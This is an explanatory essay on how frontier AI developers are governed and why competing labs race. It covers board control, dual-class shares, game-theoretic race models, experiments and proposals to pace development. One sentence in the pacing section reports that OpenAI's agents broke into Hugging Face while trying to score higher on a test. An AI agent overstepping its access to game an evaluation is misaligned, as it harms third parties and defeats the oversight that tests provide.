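# Can market forces steward frontier AI? Corporate charters, boards, trusts, audits and law

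## Who controls a company that builds frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Five of the best known are American or are owned by an American company: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who can make which decisions inside a company. At most companies it mainly interests investors, but at a frontier AI developer it also interests the wider public, because the people in charge decide when a model is safe enough to release, and a bad decision could hurt people who have never bought anything from the company. Some founders doubted early on that the profit motive would be enough to guide such decisions, so they set up unusual structures.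 OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls the business. Anthropic's founders created a trust that now chooses most of the company's directors.

### How control of an ordinary company works

Founders form a corporation in the United States by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state, often Delaware. The certificate sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes that go with them. In a large company, few shareholders run anything. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can fire the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and the staff do the rest, including deciding how long to test a model. A shareholder who wants more testing has to persuade these people or help elect new directors.

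Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in the interests of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. Judges rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision, so a board has room to spend money on safety. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think directors often misread the law as requiring them to maximize the value of the shares. Lawsuits over a breach of these duties normally come from shareholders. An outsider whom the company has injured must sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

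Venture capital firms that fund a startup usually take seats on its board, along with preferred shares that often let them veto major decisions, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Once they control the board, they can hire and fire senior managers, set the budget and push for a sale. Founders can lose almost all of their ownership this way. At NetScaler, a startup in one of the lawsuits the paper cites, the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of the company and the founder with 3%.

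Founders with enough bargaining power avoid that fate through dual-class shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, or none, while the founders keep a class with far more votes per share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures, which show that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies it was 15 of 31. Large investors have fought the practice for years, but Ritter found that dual-class technology companies since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That doesn't prove that founder control makes companies better, because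 the founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can demand it.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. Suppose a developer sells access to a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's records. The developer has its fee and the customer has the records. The hospital and its patients bear the cost, and nothing in the price of the subscription reflects it. (Externalities can also be good: if a developer publishes a method for making models safer, its rivals benefit without paying.)

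In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a model today or test it for three more months. Waiting would cost it $200 million in profit. The extra tests would prevent, on average, $50 million of harm to customers and $1 billion of harm to everyone else. The developer counts the $50 million in full because it bears that harm through refunds and cancelled contracts. If it bears none of the other harm, it compares $50 million with $200 million and releases today. Counting the harm to everyone, waiting would have been better by $850 million.

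This is why harm to outsiders is hard for markets to prevent. A company loses something when a dissatisfied customer switches to a rival, an uneasy engineer resigns or a worried investor sells. The hospital never dealt with the developer, so it has nothing to withdraw. It can use the law instead, by suing after the harm occurs or asking the legislature for protection beforehand.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes AI harms that can reach outsiders, from racial and gender bias and the loss of privacy to terrorism, disinformation and, in the view of some observers, a superintelligent system that pursues its goals at humanity's expense. Even without superintelligence, ordinary misuse creates the externality problem, which grows with the size of the harm.

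### Who controls which developer

The power to choose directors is the plainest form of control, and the five developers have distributed it in different ways. As of December 2026:

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Shares on a stock exchange? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | No, but preparing to list |
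| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' single share decides the other seats | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold roughly half the votes | Yes (Alphabet) |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders; the founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Yes |
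| xAI | Division of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes | Yes (SpaceX), since June 2026 |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but they put different people in charge.

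At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints all the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from special voting rights that only the Foundation has, not from the size of its stake. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding signed by the company that month, the Foundation keeps this control for as long as it holds a particular class of stock. OpenAI took a first formal step towards selling shares to the public in June 2026, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but had still not listed in early December.

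Anthropic went public first, raising $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The buyers got very little control. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that American law requires before such a sale, the trust chooses most directors, and one share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else. As Lichtenberg quotes from the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a vote.

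xAI is no longer an independent company. In March 2025 it acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, so who controls xAI now depends on who controls SpaceX. By October the business had gone through three names, and Musk had suggested a fourth (Lange, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*).

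SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class B shares carry ten votes each and that their holders alone elect a majority of the board. Musk controls the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of all votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) described a letter in which overseers of investment funds protested that Musk would have 79% of the control with 42% of the equity. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so he would have to vote for his own removal.

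Nasdaq defines a "controlled company" as one in which a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company may skip some of the exchange's governance rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent. SpaceX and Anthropic are both controlled companies, and SpaceX told investors that it intended to use exemptions of this kind.

So ordinary investors cannot vote out the board at any of these developers, with the possible exception of Alphabet, where they would need nearly every vote that Page and Brin do not hold. This means the standard way for markets to discipline a company, in which unhappy shareholders replace the directors, is mostly unavailable. Investors can still refuse to put in more money, or sell their shares and push down the price, which hurts staff who are paid in stock.

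Control also depends on more than votes. Anthropic relies on the owner of a direct competitor, SpaceX, for some of its computing power, under a contract that Axios lists at $1.25 billion a month. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for staff, suppliers and partners whose large stake in future profits gives them both reason and power to push for profit. OpenAI's nonprofit board acted within its legal rights when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's own employees brought him back within days.

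### Markets, founders, legislators and the state

People who agree that frontier AI could do serious harm still disagree about who should restrain its developers. Some would rely mainly on markets. A developer whose model leaks files or invents answers loses customers to a more careful rival, and investors who expect this will value the careful company more highly, so the profit motive gives companies good reason to take care. The economist Milton Friedman defended the general principle, arguing in a 1970 essay that a company should pursue profit within the law and leave social goals to governments, and in a 1980 book with Rose Friedman that competition protects consumers better than regulators do. For AI, the argument is strongest when the person harmed is also the paying customer. Friedman did not expect markets alone to protect people outside the transaction, and left rules about matters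 such as pollution to the state.

Hart and Zingales think this division of labour fails. In their 2017 paper, the starting point for *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, they argue that governments cannot write rules good enough to make companies bear all the costs they impose on others. They add that preventing harm is often cheaper than repairing it, as when leaving coal unburned costs less than scrubbing the pollution out of the air afterwards. (Similarly, nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published it for download.) They also think shareholders may prefer a cleaner company to a slightly richer one, and that companies should serve those preferences too.

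Founders can also try to build a mission into the structure of the company. Hart and Zingales suggest several ways, including binding clauses in the charter, dual-class shares and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic is the most prominent company to argue for this approach and try it. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the company's five trustees, who have no financial stake in it, as a way to keep its governance in line with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But all these devices move power from shareholders to a board or a controlling owner, and whether that helps depends on who receives it. Dual-class shares can protect a safety mission from investors, but they also protect Musk's position at SpaceX. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter predicts that even well-meant versions will be subject to "amoral drift", the tendency of companies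 to shed social commitments under pressure from the market for their shares. It predicts that superstakeholders will apply that pressure where shareholders cannot.

Fan and Nguyen studied the special structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, judged them full of conflicts of interest, and proposed amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. A company can redesign its own safeguards, but it cannot repeal a statute. Competition is another reason to prefer law, because a developer that slows down alone may just lose its customers to a faster one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's disclosures to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not slow its frontier work unless the whole industry does. If even a company with Anthropic's structure will not slow down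 alone, then only a rule that covers its competitors will change the pace. An American statute would not reach developers in China.

Others worry more about what governments would do with such power. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that alarm about AI would help the largest developers obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors, leaving a government-protected cartel. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial stake, but the argument is an old one in the economics of regulation and doesn't depend on who makes it. Officials might also use their power to punish a developer they dislike. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the US Department of War had unlawfully retaliated by using a supply-chain designation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which lists the ruling among the events that bear on Anthropic's value.

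## Why competing companies move faster than they would choose together

A developer may rush a model out because the harm would fall on outsiders, but it may also rush when a disaster would ruin the developer too. If it waits, a rival that is no more careful may take the market, and the delay will have cost money and prevented little harm. In a development race like this, finishing first brings a large reward, so each company gains by moving faster than its rivals, and all of them can end up moving faster than any of them would like.

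Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the developers' position to a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each can do better by betraying the other. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because betrayal is always a player's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in some formal models of AI races a company does best by slowing down if the danger to its own profits is large enough.

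### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later researchers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its talent, money and other resources) and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

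A winner whose AI works gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, which is also its payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. So it stays behind when

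(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing its place, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win, for a payoff of almost 0.4 rather than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. So the leader accepts a 60% chance of losing everything, although it would much prefer to move more slowly.

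The average danger depends on how often leads are this small. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With μ = 2 and an enmity, *e*, of 0.5, their formula gives an average disaster probability of 23% for two teams and 45% for five, where the gap between first and second is smaller on average. Raising enmity to 1 increases the two-team probability to 42%.

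The model's most surprising result is that teams are safer when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. The two teams in the same example then choose full safety, and the risk with five teams drops from 45% to 20%. When capabilities are known, the leader cuts safety because it knows exactly how close the runner-up is. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell whether a small cut would win it the race, but it knows that the cut would make its own AI more dangerous if it did win.

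### Sharing the winner's profits

Merging teams or building trust between them would lower the risk in this model. Another option is to make losing the race less painful. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits they make from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2020, mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the race model and found that it would also make the race safer.

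In Bova and colleagues' version, the winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. Each company values a donated dollar at 1 − *w* of a dollar it keeps, where the discount *w* is between 0 and 1. The winner and loser value the gifts equally, so a company gains less by winning rather than losing. The enmity in the formula for the leader's safety shrinks to (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*) of its original value.

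In the same race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, companies might value a donated dollar at 80 cents (*w* = 0.2). If the winner must then give away half the prize, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. If the winner must give away 65%, the leader can be fully safe. Its expected payoff then rises from 0.4 to about 0.87, because it is better off keeping a modest share for certain than competing for the whole prize and probably destroying it.

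This depends heavily on how much companies value the gifts. In this example, if they value a donated dollar at less than about 29 cents, no clause makes the leader better off. An ordinary company that answers to shareholders may well value it at less than that. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up profits alone. They also acknowledge that the clause may be hard to enforce, because a company that has just built transformative AI may be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

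### A race in which speed itself is the danger

In the 2013 model, speed is dangerous only because teams skip precautions to go faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies a different danger, that capabilities grow faster than people learn to control them. Gan follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field.

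Each of the three companies divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research, and safety research. Better models speed up capability research. Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Both using a capable model and training a stronger one that nobody yet understands are dangerous. Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also means spending longer with each dangerous model. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the future profits of all three.

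The companies also compete for a prize, which represents commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In Gan's main case, a company that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 33% if all three arrive together.

Each company has to decide whether one more month of delay is worth it. Gan measures the benefit of the month by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. Three costs then set the size of the reduction that a racing company demands:

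- Profits arrive a month later. At 3% a year, this costs 0.25% a month.
- The delay protects the future profits of all three companies, but each counts only its own. To make up for this, the reduction has to be three times as large, which adds 0.50%.
- The delay hands rivals better odds of winning the prize, which adds 7.5%.

So a racing company accepts another month only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. A common rule that slows everyone equally removes the second and third costs, since the companies then count the whole danger and somebody wins the prize at any speed. Under such a rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. The results are as follows, where each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety:

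| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
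| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row comes close to a halt. Takeoff still ends within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so by month 69 each company has about 2,900 times its starting amount. A rule that allows a delay of at most a year is closer to what a government might adopt, and it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

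Gan's common rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff, so it also does not set the best pace for society. Harm to outsiders is a reason to go even slower, and the benefits customers get from better models are a reason to go faster.

### What Gan assumed

The main inputs are assumptions rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's future value, and that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research. He then set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that 50%.

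That last step weakens one of his main conclusions, that the contest for the prize causes most of the excess speed. As Gan himself points out, if companies race this hard, and impatience and shared danger explain only a little of it, the contest has to explain the rest. The contest's share also depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but if the shared danger is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so neither has a single correct share.

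Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers that probability to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Racing is still worse for the companies than a common rule, but the stakes are much smaller. The contest's average share also falls to 44%, so the shared danger matters more than the prize.

Below about 11.8%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because the danger is too small to hold companies back to 50% research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give lower median estimates, of 5% to 10%. He replies that those estimates are not specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. That seems fair, but the size of the effect still depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

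### Restraint by one company, audits and open research

If only one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three made the same cut. The other two can still cause a disaster that ends everyone's profits, and the careful company has mostly given up its chance of winning the prize. A joint promise without enforcement wouldn't hold either, because each company would gain by breaking it. Given these numbers, Anthropic's apparent unwillingness to slow down alone makes sense.

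Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He finds that it would not slow the race, because each company would still have as much to gain from speed. As a best case for audits, he supposes that they lead every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the companies respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which offsets part of the gain. With the same 25% on safety and a common rule on speed, the probability is 4.1%.

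Gan's result applies to audits that leave a company free to go as fast as it likes. If failing an audit blocked the company's next training run, the audit would itself limit speed. Gan also doesn't model how well audits detect problems, so his result doesn't show that audits are useless.

In Gan's model, publishing research slows companies down better than auditing it does. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could gain a lead by hurrying, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings. What they publish also reaches foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out of the model.

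### When two companies can hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, each company fixes its research effort once, at the start. Real companies watch each other and adjust, so they can punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. If the more advanced company moves beyond what current safety research can handle, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

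Whether the companies race depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the risk as an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would be as bad for a company as the rising risk it faces in a race. There are three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race. This threshold is the extra growth in profits that both enjoy if they race together, so at a lower risk neither has any reason to hold back.
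- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, they keep pace with safety research. This larger threshold is the growth that a company loses by slowing down alone. Above it, slowing down pays even against a rival that never slows.
- In between, both outcomes can last, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off if they both kept to the pace of safety research, but each races if it expects the other to. In an example with these numbers, a leader facing a racing rival earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races, a difference of 1.5% that is enough to make it race.

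Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can develop a model for some time before its rival sees it, the company can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that the rival's later response won't erase. In the middle case, the companies can keep to a slower pace only if each would find out soon enough that the other had sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on models it hasn't released.

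Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team that knows a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. When companies can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge lets them catch cheating early. Today's developers release models every few months, which seems closer to the second situation, so I think the case for openness is stronger than the case for secrecy.

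The thresholds reflect only disasters that would end the companies' own profits. A danger that would hurt millions of outsiders but leave both companies in business adds nothing to the hazard, so it would not slow the companies down. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if companies take some of the wider losses into account.

### People playing the race

Models show what perfectly calculating companies would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in the same position by recruiting participants online and pairing them as rival companies. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

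Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

At the higher risk levels, the players' shared interest in safety conflicted with each player's incentive to get ahead. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Yet a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a player who always chose Safe, and in a nine-round game that move carried a risk of only 10% even in the 90% group.

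The main analysis covers 2,888 choices made from the second round on by 338 people in 172 pairs. They played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the players weren't. A player's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict how they played either.

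The clearest of the other patterns the researchers found was that people copied their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled if their rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Players who were ahead played Unsafe less often only when both players had just played Safe, and whether this result was statistically significant depended on whether the analysis included the player's first move (*p* = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often.

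Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition raised risk-taking. The players also bore the risk themselves, while much of the risk from AI falls on people other than its developers. The experiment does support the idea, from Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, that racing can reinforce itself, because players responded more clearly to each other than to the size of the danger.

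*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had AI models play the same game, with up to five players. Different models used very different strategies, and some could reproduce the rules but lost track of the score, so they are poor substitutes for human executives.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, AI developers were talking about slowing down. In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a test. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".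 The same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Until then Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety. Amodei now thought that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, because AI had advanced so fast since the summer that prevention needed time to catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, voiced support. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

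In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was likely to lead to bad outcomes but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares.

The models partly support this suspicion. A rule that slows everybody equally leaves the leader in front. In the slower outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the trailing company keeps racing until it has caught up, while the leader waits. So a leader has a selfish reason to prefer a binding rule over restraint based on mutual trust. Gan's results favour such a rule for other reasons, but the leader's interest in it is a good argument for having somebody else write it.

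### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which forms of safety coordination they would permit.

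A good motive may not be much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Gan's common rule would invite similar suspicion because its pace maximizes the companies' joint payoff, as a cartel would. Customers would get more computing power at each level of capability but wait longer for better models, and Gan draws no conclusion about whether they would gain overall.

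Some kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which courts would weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them outright. An agreement on how to test a model fits that description better than an agreement on how long to wait before building one. Companies can also slow down without agreeing to anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company holds back because it expects its rival to respond, and American law generally allows competitors to act alike as long as they decide separately.

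The most reliable solution is a statute. If Congress set the pace, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and none could gain by quietly dropping out. So antitrust law mainly obstructs private deals, which Gan's model suggests would be fragile anyway.

### Does safety really cost speed?

The weakest assumption in the 2013 model is that every increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues give a sense of how much this matters by varying the maximum capability, μ. When μ is higher, a team gains less from skimping on precautions relative to what it gains from skill. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, raising μ from 2 to 10 cuts the average probability of disaster from 23% to about 5%. If precautions didn't slow teams at all, teams would no longer race to drop them.

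Being careful may not always put a company at a large disadvantage. OpenAI lost training time in July because its agents were not under control, so poor safety slowed it down. Anthropic set out to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, and by September it was ahead. But one company's success is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have led for reasons unrelated to its care. And Amodei, who had the most to gain from saying that safety and speed go together, concluded that his industry needed to slow down.

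Whether safety slows a company down depends on what the company must do to be safe. Training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, but holding back a finished model for three months of tests, or until safety research catches up, delays its release. The experiment doesn't show how common each case is, because its designers made Safe the slower choice.

The companies in Gan's model are in danger because they improve their AI faster than safety knowledge grows, and they do so because a slower company is less likely to win the prize. This would be true even if precautions were free. Neglecting safety research doesn't save the companies time, since they could take the computing power for it from serving customers. Customers have little influence on who wins, because the prize goes to companies that arrive early and no buyer in any of these models pays more for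 a safer product.

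## When customers, investors and recruits reward safety

Buyers have a reason to pay more for a safer product, because they are often the first to suffer when it fails. If a travel agency's chatbot misstates the terms for cancelling a booking, the agency has to deal with the angry customer. It will want a chatbot that makes fewer such mistakes, and a developer that supplies one can charge more. The best case for relying on markets starts with buyers like this agency. Investors and job applicants could add to the pressure by avoiding developers they consider reckless.

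### Why competing businesses spend on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the travel agency's situation mathematically. A single developer sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. The AI lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, and only the businesses are fined or lose reputation as a result.

The developer moves first, by choosing how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each business separately over the fee. Each business can add safety training of its own before competing for customers. The accident cost of each unit that a business sells is

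*b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *n* is the amount of safety data the developer uses and *k* is the amount the business adds. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the developer's general-purpose data is less useful for the business's particular task. A higher β means that extra data reduces accidents faster, and *b* sets how costly accidents are.

Each business has a target level of safety, beyond which more data would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. If the target is 100 and the developer's training provides 60, the business adds the remaining 40.

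Competition raises this target above the level that would maximize the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Suppose five businesses sell products that score 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Tsoy's formulas then imply that about 57% of what one business gains by cutting its accident costs comes out of the other four's profits. A business deciding alone counts that part as a gain, but the five deciding together would ignore it because it only moves money between them. If doubling the data halves the accidents, each business aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximize their combined profit.

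Adding competitors can still make each business less careful. With more rivals, each business sells less and so gains less from making every sale safer. In the same example, going from two businesses to five lowers each one's target by about 17%. The developer may make up for this, because its safety work is worth more when more businesses use it.

### Why the developer may do too little

The developer's safety training helps every business, so it is often the cheapest way to prevent accidents. But the developer pays for the training before it negotiates its fees, and each business then keeps part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost the developer $6 million and save ten businesses $1 million each. If every negotiation splits the savings equally, the developer collects $5 million and loses money, so it doesn't do the training. The ten businesses would be willing to fund the training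 jointly, but they don't because each negotiates with the developer separately.

This doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the businesses add their own training, they fill whatever gap the developer leaves, and the product ends up just as safe at a higher cost. The danger is greater when the businesses rely entirely on the developer, because then nobody fills the gap.

Tsoy's main model has only one developer, so it can't show whether a careful developer would win customers from a careless one. It also assumes that AI doesn't let one business drive the others out of the market. By design, it leaves out catastrophic risk and covers common, fairly small failures, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data.

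### Helping buyers see what they are buying

The businesses in Tsoy's model know how safe their AI is, but real buyers often don't. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats this uncertainty as a market failure that better information could partly fix. It proposes four mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement (buyers set conditions for what they purchase) and due diligence (investors examine a company before putting money into it).

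Their argument rests on a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = *E* − λσ,

where *E* is the expected return, σ (the standard deviation) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects an AI system to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $8 million. If λ is 0.5, the system is worth $6 million to the bank. If good evidence of safety cuts the standard deviation to $4 million, the value rises to $8 million, so the bank would pay up to $2 million more for a system with that evidence.

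Standard disclosures would let buyers and investors compare developers on the same terms. Tomei and colleagues list subjects to standardize, including a model's intended behaviour and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. A large buyer could then refuse any model without acceptable test results, and an investor could ask for them before buying shares.

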